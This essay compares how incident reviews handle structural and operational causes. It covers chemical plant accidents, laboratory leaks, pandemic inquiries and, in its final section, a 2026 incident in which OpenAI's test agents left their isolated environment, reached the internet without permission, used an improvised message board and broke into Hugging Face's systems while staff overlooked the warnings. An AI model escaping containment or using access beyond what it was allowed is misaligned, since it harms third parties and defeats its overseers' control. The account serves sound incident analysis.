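The Chemical Safety Board, whose investigation of Texas City went furthest, is at risk. It has a budget of about $14 million a year and cannot issue fines or citations, according to ASSP's *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly tried to close it. According to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*, the White House argued that the board duplicates work by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency. That argument doesn't account for the board's work at Texas City, which included investigating OSHA's own performance.

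Congress has so far disagreed with the White House about funding the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. In January, large majorities in both chambers approved spending bills that funded the board until 30 September (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, 2026). The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* then gave the president's proposal for the following year as $0. A stopgap law keeps federal agencies running until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). After that, the board again depends on Congress for funding, a weakness that a publicly funded board for AI incidents would share.

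On 26 May 2026 a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. Within days, the local congresswoman appealed to the administration to fund the board investigating the failure (OPB, 2026). The board is still investigating and has not yet determined the cause. Its interim finding is that an inspection contractor had judged the tank unfit for service ten months earlier, and that the company had neither repaired it nor taken it out of use (Rush, 2026, *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure*).

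Some of the board's recent work concerns plant operations rather than budgets and corporate governance. In September it published its report on a furnace explosion at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania, which it traced to valves that someone had opened by mistake (gHale, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*, 2026). A month earlier it had completed its investigation of an explosion that killed two people at a U.S. Steel plant in the same state. The board recommended written policies and procedures for flushing gas valves (Associated Press, *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2*, 2026).

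## Reviews of laboratory leaks

Governments largely decide how many laboratories for dangerous microbes to fund, where to put them and who inspects them. People reviewing a leak can therefore ask whether the laboratory should have had the microbe and whether the right body was supervising the laboratory, as well as whether staff handled the microbe properly. The Texas City investigators, by contrast, had no reason to ask whether the country needed refineries. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL). The strictest two, BSL-3 and BSL-4, are called high containment and rely on measures such as filtered air and restricted entry.

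### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

Smallpox had stopped spreading naturally when Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill on 11 August 1978. She worked one floor above a laboratory where the virologist Henry Bedson studied the virus. She died a month later, the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother also caught it but recovered. Bedson took his own life while in quarantine.

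The government asked the microbiologist Reginald Shooter to investigate. His *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (1980) concluded that Parker had caught a strain the laboratory handled in late July. His team thought the virus had probably travelled up a service duct to a room where she used the telephone. The report also found that some of the laboratory's staff had no special training.

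Shooter then examined the people responsible for supervising Bedson. WHO inspectors had told Bedson in May that his rooms did not meet their standards, but had asked for only a few changes in procedure. A British advisory group on dangerous pathogens had inspected the laboratory twice and let the work continue. WHO wanted as few laboratories as possible to keep the virus, and Bedson's was due to close at the end of the year. He had told WHO that he was doing less smallpox work, but he was doing more, apparently to finish before it closed. Closing laboratories was a sensible structural measure, but in Birmingham the deadline may have raised the risk for a few months.

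Shooter submitted his findings in December 1978, and the health department sent out advance copies, including one to a trade union (Hansard, 1979). HSE prosecuted the university, but magistrates acquitted it in 1979 after defence experts disputed the theory that the virus had travelled through a duct. The findings could not be officially published until July 1980, when the last legal obstacle had gone. Nobody has established how the virus reached Parker. But Shooter's criticism of the supervision does not depend on the route, because the virus came from a laboratory that inspectors knew to be substandard.

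### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, 2007

On 3 August 2007, vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from the laboratories at Pirbright. The disease rarely affects people but spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. The strain was an old one that laboratories kept for research and vaccines. Three organisations at Pirbright worked with it: the mainly publicly funded Institute for Animal Health, the vaccine maker Merial, and a small company called Stabilitech. By the end of September the disease had reached eight farms.

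HSE led the investigation because it regulated laboratories that handled human pathogens, although it had no such role at Pirbright. In a report that September, it set out how the virus had probably escaped. Waste water carried live virus into the site's drains, which were old and leaked into the soil, and heavy rain in July made the leakage worse. Builders were working close to the drains, and between 20 and 25 July their lorries probably carried contaminated soil off the site and along a lane near the first infected farm.

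The Scientist reported that HSE criticised the poor control of people and vehicles and the incomplete records. HSE also sent a safety alert to other sites, "simply to remind operators of their obligations".

A reminder could not repair the drains. Channel 4 News obtained a letter about their condition that Merial had written in July 2004 to Defra, the government department responsible for farming. According to WSWS (2007), a socialist news site, the minister, Hilary Benn, admitted that Merial and the institute had long disagreed over who should pay for the repairs. Both continued to use the drains during the dispute.

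A second review, chaired by the biologist Brian Spratt, found that the institute had lacked the money to keep its ageing buildings at the highest standard of safety. Defra paid for about 65% of the institute's work and licensed and inspected the site. If its inspectors had demanded new drains, Defra might have had to help pay for them and wait longer for its research. Spratt could not settle this issue in a few weeks, but he recommended that somebody else examine it, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Sixth Report*.

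The government gave that job to Sir Bill Callaghan and explicitly instructed him to examine Defra's role as regulator, licensor, inspector and major customer (Callaghan, 2007). He recommended that HSE take over the regulation of animal pathogens in three phases, and Defra announced that Benn had accepted all his recommendations. HSE has inspected Pirbright and similar laboratories since April 2008, but a later UK Government paper shows that Defra still issued the licences.

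A fourth review, by Iain Anderson, covered the handling of the whole outbreak. According to The Cattle Site's *Lessons Learned*, he judged that the good easily outweighed the bad, but that the virus should never have escaped.

These reviews covered funding, oversight and the state of the buildings as well as daily practice. The institute stayed at Pirbright, among livestock farms, and the government went ahead with the new laboratories it had already planned. The UK parliamentary committee warned that HSE would need more money and veterinary expertise for its new role. HSE later used its powers, and the institute, now called the Pirbright Institute, pleaded guilty to a licence breach in which no virus escaped and paid a £22,000 fine.

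### Anthrax and bird flu at the CDC, 2014

When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated its own accidents, it concentrated much more on procedure. On 5 June 2014 a scientist at its Atlanta campus prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, to test a quick way of identifying species. The scientist treated the bacteria with a chemical that should have killed them. When the test plates showed no growth after a day, staff moved the samples to less secure laboratories. On 13 June somebody noticed bacteria growing on a plate. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, but none is known to have fallen ill.

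CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax* identified the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff as the main cause of the incident. It also cited a method of killing the bacteria that nobody had properly tested, and the use of a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have done. The last cause points to substitution, which is a strong remedy, so an internal review of laboratory practice can produce such remedies and can examine whether a particular experiment needed a dangerous microbe.

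While CDC was investigating, its leaders learned of another mistake. Earlier that year, one of its influenza laboratories had contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, where chickens unexpectedly died. That laboratory told its CDC colleagues in May, but the news took about six weeks to reach CDC's leaders, partly because staff did not understand the reporting rules. CDC attributed the contamination to the lack of an approved protocol and to a scientist who had not followed best practice. Like the technician on the stairs, the scientist had been hurrying to a staff meeting.

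CDC first closed both laboratories and stopped all transfers of biological material from its most secure ones, according to AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014). These measures were temporary, and the longer-term remedies included better procedures and, as ISHN reported, a single point of accountability for laboratory safety across the agency. By November 2015 CDC said it had carried out 91 recommendations from its safety reviews, but some of the rest had no deadline (HSToday).

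Similar mistakes continued. In December 2014 a CDC laboratory sent samples that may have contained live Ebola virus to a less secure one. In 2015 investigators discovered that a military laboratory had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 others because it wrongly assumed that its treatment killed the spores. CDC did not run the military laboratory, so a review limited to CDC could not have fixed a weakness shared by several departments.

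Chinese officials gave an even narrower explanation for a leak in Lanzhou in 2019. A factory making a brucellosis vaccine for animals used expired disinfectant, so its exhaust carried live bacteria to people downwind. More than 10,000 tested positive. The expired disinfectant explains why the bacteria survived, but not why the factory had no other way to detect or stop them before they reached a populated area. The officials' remedy went beyond that cause, since they revoked the factory's licence to make the vaccine.

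### When the inspector has a stake in the work

At Pirbright the regulator was the laboratory's main customer. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program must inspect laboratories belonging to the two agencies that run it. The programme oversees work with certain pathogens that could threaten public health or farming, including anthrax. CDC runs one half of it, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, runs the other.

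An inspector who closes a laboratory run by their own agency may delay a colleague's research or embarrass the head of the agency. Even an honest inspector may find a doubtful case more acceptable when refusing it would harm their employer.

In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the programme was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw. The two agencies had tried to reduce the problem by inspecting each other's laboratories. But GAO found that APHIS had led at least three inspections of Department of Agriculture laboratories in 2015, after its officials overlooked a change to the agreement.

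Officials also saw advantages in the arrangement, because inspectors could consult CDC and APHIS scientists about unfamiliar equipment and the programme could respond quickly to an accident such as the military anthrax shipments. GAO based its criticism mainly on general standards that it had also applied to nuclear safety and to oil and gas. The criticism is a good reason to worry about bias, but it doesn't show that biased inspections caused a leak.

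CDC and APHIS carried out all 11 of GAO's recommendations. They documented who reports to whom, made sure they inspected each other's laboratories, and paid for an outside review of the programme's independence. None required the programme to leave the two agencies, and it stayed there. Britain had gone further after Pirbright by giving inspection to a separate agency.

### How many laboratories are enough?

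Eight years earlier, GAO had raised the larger question of how many high-containment laboratories the country needed. Federal agencies had been building them since the 1990s, and faster after the 2001 anthrax attacks. Each agency judged what it needed for its own work, but nobody assessed the national need. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) asked the president's national security adviser to name a single body to do so. GAO returned to the subject in reports of the same name in 2013 and 2014.

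| Year | What GAO wanted or found | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | One body to decide how many laboratories the country needs, assess their combined risk and develop national building standards | White House staff disagreed in 2012, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented |
| 2009 | A clear definition of exposure, and a way to share lessons from accidents | Agencies revised the definition and created an anonymous hotline |
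| 2013 | Regular assessments of research needs, and a study of whether to set national standards | GAO closed both as implemented after the White House science office said it was doing them |
| 2014 | Oversight was "fragmented and largely self-policing" | GAO made no new recommendations |
| 2017 | Stronger safeguards for the Select Agent Program's independence | The agencies adopted them, but the programme stayed where it was |

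The narrower requests succeeded but the broadest failed, which fits the earlier evidence that organisations complete weak actions more often than strong ones. The label "implemented" also covers very different results. The science office satisfied GAO's 2013 request on standards by saying a working group was examining whether they were needed, which didn't mean any standards would follow. A 2015 White House memorandum recommended steps that would have met the 2009 request, but GAO later testified that the country still had no single body for the task.

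The science office disputed both that the number of laboratories had grown and that growth increased the overall risk, according to CIDRAP's *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps*. GAO replied that the risks add up even if no single laboratory becomes more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose each laboratory independently has a 1 in 500 chance of a serious leak in any year.

- With 100 laboratories, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.
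- With 300 laboratories, it is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%.

GAO's reasoning is right if each new laboratory adds its own work. It is less clearly right if new laboratories take over work from older, leakier ones, or if the same number of experiments is spread over more sites. More laboratories may also develop vaccines faster. Finding the right number of laboratories would require comparing these effects, which GAO wanted the single body to do.

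### Did the reviews cause structural change?

Three large changes followed laboratory accidents. Smallpox stocks ended up in two laboratories, Britain moved the regulation of animal pathogens, and the United States paused funding for some risky research. This sequence does not show that reviews caused the changes, so they do not necessarily contradict the view that reviews leave structural causes alone.

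Before Parker fell ill, WHO was already persuading laboratories to destroy their smallpox stocks or hand them over. By 1984 only one laboratory in Atlanta and one in Moscow officially held the virus. Her death probably made the remaining laboratories more willing to give it up. Shooter's findings may have helped too, but the process would almost certainly have continued without them. It also missed some forgotten vials of smallpox, which staff found in July 2014 in a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

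The review had much more effect at Pirbright. Defra (2008) cited Callaghan's conclusion that the department should not regulate work for which it was a major customer in its official case for changing the law. HSE took over inspection only four months after he reported. Two conditions made this easier than most structural changes. Ministers had asked Callaghan about Defra's role, so he could criticise it without exceeding his mandate. HSE was also ready to take over because it already inspected laboratories that handled human pathogens.

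Callaghan may not have been neutral, because until that autumn he had chaired the commission that oversaw HSE. Birkland's warning about self-interested investigators may apply, but the solution also addressed a conflict of interest that Spratt had identified independently.

The accidents did more than the reviews to bring about the American pause. In October 2014 the White House cited recent accidents at federal laboratories when it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, a type of "gain-of-function" research. But neither CDC accident involved such an experiment, and CDC's reviews had not called for a pause. Scientists had been arguing about this research since 2011, when two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between ferrets, and the accidents gave its critics an opportunity. In December 2017 the government replaced the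 pause with a new review process for such experiments.

Pirbright is the only case in which a large structural change can be traced fairly confidently to a review. The other two cases better fit Boin and colleagues' account, in which a crisis helps people who already wanted reform.

### American policy on risky pathogens up to 2026

The 2017 review process required agencies to refer certain proposals to the Department of Health and Human Services before funding them. In 2023 GAO found that the policy did not make clear how the department reached its decisions, and that gaps in it might let some research escape proper oversight. The White House issued broader rules in May 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the new rules to the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin remains unresolved, and to concern about American-funded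 bat virus studies in Wuhan.

President Trump ordered a stricter policy in May 2025 and told agencies to suspend potentially dangerous research until it was in place. Reason (2025) reported that the government missed its deadlines for the new policy. The United States Government (2026) issued it in July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of gain-of-function research, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment, if the work could seriously harm society. It also bans re-creating extinct pathogens if that could cause such harm.

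This policy rules out some experiments altogether, an option CDC's reviews did not address. In the hierarchy of controls it counts as elimination, at least for federally funded work. But eliminating a hazard can also eliminate useful research. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, reported that the 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain suspended, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on valuable work. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thought the wording could prove too permissive or too restrictive (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

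The policy partly separates funding from oversight. A single review board must examine proposals that come close to the banned categories, and its members may not have conflicts of interest. However, the funding agencies set up the board, government officials can sit on it, and it only makes recommendations to the agency that would pay for the work. Researchers first judge their own proposals, though the board may audit up to a quarter of those they declare safe. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

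In *High Risk Research* (2026), published six months before the policy, GAO asked the health department to publish key information about its risk reviews. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. The new board must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. This partly meets GAO's request, although the policy resulted from the president's order.

Neither the ban nor the board covers privately funded research at institutions that receive no federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation. NIH is revising its general safety rules, which have applied only to work with engineered genetic material. A draft from August 2026 would extend them to natural pathogens and toxins, and would require institutions to report every incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory (NIH (2026)). Following the rules would still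 be a condition of NIH funding, so NIH would continue to regulate research it funds.

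## Reviews of pandemics

Nobody has established whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory leak, but reviewers can still judge how governments prepared and responded. Governments and international bodies also held large rounds of review after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 to 2016 Ebola epidemic. Comparing the three rounds helps to show whether reviewers miss structural causes, or identify them but governments don't address them.

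### What WHO's after-action reviews ask

WHO's guidance offers four review formats, according to the British charity Patient Safety Learning: a debrief, working groups, interviews with key people, or a mixture. In every format, responders compare their work with their earlier plans and then ask why events turned out as they did, as WHO's *After action review* sets out.

Participants in an after-action review are asked why things happened, which allows for structural answers, but they may not know them. WHO (2019) explains in its manual for facilitators that the method relies mainly on responders' own experience and perceptions. A nurse can report that the gloves ran out in the second week but probably doesn't know that the finance ministry cut the stockpile's budget three years earlier. WHO wants facilitators to lead the group towards root causes, but ECDC, the European Union's disease control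 agency, found that the after-action reviews it examined typically made no reference to root cause analysis or similar methods.

A review's scope can also exclude senior decisions. *A methodological approach to intra-action reviews* describes how Irish health protection staff reviewed their COVID-19 work in 2021, during the country's fourth wave. They assessed only their own functions, citing WHO's advice that a narrow scope helps people learn. That was reasonable for staff with so little time, but the review did not examine the ministers who set their budget.

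Funders may also attend. According to *A Knowledge Management System for health emergencies*, organisers usually invite them to pay for recommendations that are "high-impact easy to implement". This makes it more likely that some recommendations will be carried out, but it also encourages responders to propose easy ones.

*Simulation exercises and after action reviews* (Copper, Mayigane and colleagues, 2020) covers reports from 42 of the 63 after-action reviews that WHO supported from 2016 to 2019. It sorts their contents by the 13 capacities that international health rules require of every country. Health services came up in 41 reports, and risk communication and the national emergency framework in 39 each. Legislation and financing, another of the 13, was not among the five most common.

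The most common recommendations in Copper and colleagues' study included regular training, action plans, standard procedures, clearer roles and lessons for spokespeople. Reviews also commonly recommended better isolation facilities, so not all the fixes were procedural. The study gives no counts of recommendations and doesn't rate their strength. About three-quarters of the reports came from WHO's African region, and richer countries often hold such reviews without WHO's help. Within those limits, the results suggest that after-action reviews mostly recommend remedies responders can carry out themselves.

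### Influenza in 2009

Larger reviews have gone further. After the 2009 pandemic, a WHO committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe one. Its 2011 report asked governments to create an emergency fund of about $100 million and a reserve of health workers. WHO still had neither when Ebola broke out in West Africa.

The British review was more reassuring. Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, judged in 2010 that the country's response had been proportionate and effective, and the government wrote a new influenza strategy in 2011. But the 2009 virus was mild, and a review of a mild emergency can easily approve plans that would fail in a severe one. *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), gives the official UK death toll from the 2009 virus as 457, compared with more than 225,000 from COVID-19 by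 June 2023. Hallett found that the 2011 strategy was still the government's only one for pandemics in 2020, and that officials virtually abandoned it as soon as they had to use it.

### Ebola: "ample analysis, inadequate action"

The Ebola epidemic killed about 11,000 people and led to more than 40 reviews by the end of 2016. *Post-Ebola reforms*, by Moon, Leigh and colleagues, compared seven of the main reviews and checked what had happened since. The reviews largely agreed on what had gone wrong and what to do about it.

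| What the reports wanted | Progress by January 2017 |
|---|---|
| Outside checks on each country's ability to handle outbreaks | 34 countries assessed, 31 scheduled, 129 not scheduled |
| A WHO emergency centre with clear lines of command | WHO set up an emergency programme with its own oversight committee |
| Dedicated emergency money for WHO | A fund with a target of $100 million had received $31.5 million |
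| More reliable funding for WHO as a whole | Governments did not support a 5% rise in their fees |
| More public money for research on epidemic diseases | A new vaccine coalition, CEPI, had raised $460 million |
| Fewer unjustified bans on trade and travel | Discussions, but no announced initiatives |
| Lasting arrangements to monitor the reforms | None |

Reviewers had identified the structural causes here. Many of the reports urged governments to raise their regular fees to WHO, which had not risen in cash terms since the 1990s. Governments rejected an increase that would have lifted the guaranteed share of WHO's budget only from about 20% to 21%. The emergency fund that Fineberg's committee had asked for was still two-thirds empty.

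Some changes were structural. The emergency programme reorganised part of WHO, and CEPI was a new institution. Governments were more reluctant to commit regular money or to restrict their own freedom to close borders. Cost alone doesn't explain this reluctance. Moon and colleagues cite estimates that adequate preparations worldwide would cost $3.4 billion a year, and that pandemics cost at least $60 billion a year on average. Even at $60 billion, the preparations would pay for themselves if they cut losses by 6%. But a government that pays for better laboratories shares the benefit with every other country.

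Moon and colleagues chose reports that looked beyond a single organisation or country, so these seven were more likely than most to identify structural causes. Several of the researchers had also worked on the reports, so they had reason to want governments to act on them.

### Exercise Cygnus, 2016

Before COVID-19, Britain tested its readiness for a pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 officials and health workers rehearsed an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise's report concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

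The *Table of Lessons Identified* gives four main lessons, with 22 detailed lessons under them. The government needed an overall concept of operations, should consider emergency legislation, and needed to understand better how the public would react. It also could not move extra resources into some key areas. Officials could deal with the first three largely by research and drafting, but the fourth required beds, carers and money.

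Hallett traces what happened next:

- In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza. They agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, but the minutes do not mention the exercise's central conclusion.
- In March the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. Its work plan left out the idea of keeping workers at home, along with other radical ways to slow the virus.
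- In August a senior official warned that the Department of Health had committed too few resources.
- The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. The committee of ministers never met again after February 2017.

By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Officials had drafted an emergency bill and done some work on managing extra deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, which fits the idea that expensive remedies stall. But they had not updated the 2011 strategy either, which would have taken mainly staff time.

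The UK government says on its Cygnus page that it accepted all the recommendations and that "actions on all 22" had been taken forward. Fourteen lessons could still be unfinished, because officials can take an action forward for years without completing it. Outsiders could hardly check their progress. The Local Government Association, whose members run social care, obtained the report only after another organisation went to court in 2020.

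Hallett gives three reasons for the inaction. Officials kept moving staff to more urgent work, produced documents and processes instead of solutions, and lost knowledge through frequent changes of personnel. Her complaint that reports "became an end in themselves" is close to Birkland's idea of fantasy documents. She doesn't blame Brexit alone, because the work was already behind schedule. The former ministers Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove told her that preparing for Brexit had helped, since it gave the government about 15,000 extra staff and, as other evidence confirmed, a better knowledge of supply chains. Hallett accepts some of these benefits but concludes that the government could prepare for one emergency only by neglecting another.

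Another problem, besides the lack of follow-up, was that the scenario limited what participants could learn, much as narrow terms of reference limit an inquiry. It covered only influenza, and it began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early.

### COVID-19

WHO's director-general asked Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, to lead an international review. Their Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reported in May 2021. It criticised WHO's slow alert system and the many governments that waited through February 2020 to see what would happen. Its main proposals were structural, including a council of world leaders, $5–10 billion a year for preparedness, and higher fees to cover two-thirds of WHO's core budget.

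Governments partly agreed. In 2022 they promised to raise their membership fees in stages to cover half of WHO's core budget, a far larger increase than the one they rejected in 2015. The World Bank opened a fund for pandemic preparedness, though it is much smaller than the panel wanted. In 2025 WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement but left the rules on sharing pathogen samples for later negotiation. The United States, long WHO's largest funder, has since left. Reviewers had already called for more reliable funding after Ebola, so Covid-19, the larger disaster, probably did more than the new report to change governments' minds.

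The United States held no national commission on COVID-19. Philip Zelikow, who had directed the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, led a group of experts that prepared for one. The group had no power to demand documents or testimony, and published its conclusions as a book in 2023 instead. Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Australia appointed expert commissions. Hallett accepts that such commissions may be quicker and cheaper than a British statutory inquiry, but notes that most can't compel witnesses.

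Hallett's own inquiry has that power and very broad terms of reference. It publishes its findings in modules, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* lists most of them. The government took about six months to respond to several of the early reports, so it will probably respond to the latest three in 2027.

| Module | Published | Subject and main findings | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
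| 1 | July 2024 | Preparedness: the UK had planned for the wrong pandemic; 10 recommendations | January 2025 |
| 2 | November 2025 | Political decisions: "too little, too late"; 19 recommendations | 2026 |
| 3 | March 2026 | Health care: hospitals "came close to collapse"; 10 recommendations | September 2026 |
| 4 | April 2026 | Development of vaccines and treatments, and the vaccine rollout | October 2026 |
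| 5 | July 2026 | Purchase and distribution of protective equipment, ventilators and oxygen | Likely in 2027 |
| 6 | October 2026 | Adult social care: an afterthought in planning; 8 recommendations | Likely in 2027 |
| 7 | November 2026 | Testing, contact tracing and isolation | Likely in 2027 |

The first report identified structural causes. Hallett found that emergency planning was spread across a maze of institutions, and that health and social care ran close to or beyond capacity even in normal times. Three of the ten recommendations would change who has authority. They would create a single committee of senior ministers, stop leaving such emergencies to one lead department, and set up an independent statutory body to advise on them. The others deal mostly with plans, data, exercises and outside challenge. None sets a level of spending or spare capacity, because Hallett believes elected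 politicians should decide how to allocate resources.

Later modules also mix the two kinds of remedy. One proposal in Module 2 would extend to England and Northern Ireland a legal duty to consider social and economic inequality, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. The social care report recommends clearer visiting guidance and mandatory training in end-of-life care, among other measures, according to EconoTimes' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Finds Care Home Failures as Families Describe Anger* (2026). These two changes would matter to families but wouldn't give care homes more staff. Despite the inquiry's breadth, a campaign group complains in *Clinically Vulnerable Families' Covid Inquiry Modules 6 and 7* that the two latest reports missed problems faced by people at high risk from the virus.

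### Checking whether governments act

Nobody systematically checks whether accepted recommendations are carried out, as the House of Lords committee complained in 2024. *How public inquiries can lead to change* (2017), from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, had already found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990, so Parliament often had no way of knowing whether governments had acted on the other 62.

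The COVID-19 inquiry avoids part of this problem by reporting in stages. Its final report is due by summer 2027, and the inquiry has promised that Hallett will monitor what governments do until then (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). Bereaved families have built their own tracker of the inquiry's recommendations, described in Patient Safety Learning's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* (2026). The Cabinet Office redesigned its official dashboard in November 2026.

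Early progress seems to have been fastest on the easier items. In its June 2025 update on Module 1, the UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation to publish regular reports on preparedness as closed, while those on data and a national exercise remained open. The government held the exercise, Pegasus, that autumn, though Cygnus had shown that holding an exercise is much easier than acting on its results.

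### The case for operational lessons

Ranking structural findings above operational ones may be a mistake in a pandemic, when many lives depend on practical details such as how many tests laboratories can run each day. The best evidence comes from South Korea, where MERS, a deadly coronavirus, spread through hospitals in 2015. The country quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards it built up spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. When COVID-19 arrived in January 2020, the country soon identified and isolated infected people. Taiwan did much the same after SARS.

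In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in an exercise called Alice and discussed how South Korea had used quarantine in its own outbreak. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the South Korean response and a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and neither document was finished. In September 2020 the department admitted that a fuller understanding of the Asian responses might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

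Sharing data also saves time. During the Ebola epidemic, the three worst-affected countries had no common platform for sharing case data, and some researchers delayed publishing the virus's genetic sequences. Researchers meeting at WHO in 2015 agreed that rapid, open sharing should be standard in emergencies. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Sharing the genome clearly helped, though nobody can say how much the Ebola reviews contributed.

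The timing of one decision can affect the outcome of a pandemic as much as any institution. The inquiry's second report estimated that locking down a week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That figure depends on a model, and the head of Britain's statistics regulator later wrote to the inquiry about how it had presented the modelling.

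These examples show that operational lessons deserve more respect than critics of reviews sometimes give them, though they don't show that procedural fixes are enough. South Korea also needed money for laboratories and beds. In Britain, Public Health England had designed its testing for small numbers of cases and, according to the former health secretary Matt Hancock, refused to use private laboratories. The comparison also has limits. South Korea had just lived through a frightening outbreak, while British officials had only rehearsed one, and people remember South Korea and Taiwan partly because they did well.

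Exercise Alice poses problems for both sides. Its unfinished actions included two documents that would have cost very little, so high cost can't be the only reason that governments neglect recommendations. But a detailed operational lesson was no use unless somebody was responsible for it and it specified how much capacity to build. Public Health England called a few hundred cases "large scale", so it could have prepared for an outbreak that size and still been unable to test for COVID-19 across the country.

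## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and its reviews

In the most fully reviewed AI incident so far, people noticed warnings but did not act on them, as happened after Exercise Alice. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left an isolated computer environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets.

OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Three days later it promised a "thorough review" with outside advisers and a published technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published the report on 26 August. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research groups, published the results of an inquiry they had carried out at OpenAI's invitation.

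### What staff noticed and what they decided

The models were working as agents, meaning they could use software tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI describes in its technical report what its staff noticed about the agents and when.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
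| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using such a board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had seriously compromised an internal service | They took the service offline and began repairs |
| 7 July | Leaders handling the incident had not grasped the importance of the message board | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
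| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | Staff stopped the tests, recognised the link and told Hugging Face |

The early July repairs illustrate Rasmussen's point that blocking one trigger leaves others. Staff closed the weaknesses they had found, but agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed. The tests still included tasks that were probably impossible, and the agents still had a lot of computing time to look for ways around them.

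Delay also created a problem that it would not have created in a refinery. The model behind most of the attack trained during the weeks when agents could already use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems that were off limits. If staff had stopped the training runs in late May, the model might have learned less of this behaviour.

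The decision to resume on 7 July is the hardest to explain. Responders had traced the activity to a message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI says the leaders in charge eight days later did not know this. In Rasmussen's scheme, such information should travel upwards. The report shows that it didn't, but does not identify who failed to pass it on or explain why. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts that failure in its title, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls the calendar the interesting part of OpenAI's account.

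The on-call staff may have had good reasons on 27 June. They were watching a test of whether models could break into software, so activity that looked like a break-in could easily have seemed normal. Without knowing their reasons, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they were careless, short of information or reluctant to interrupt the work.

### What the report covers

OpenAI limited the report to "technical lessons". It said it was still separately reviewing how it responds to misalignment, where an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. Most of the decisions in the table belong to that second review.

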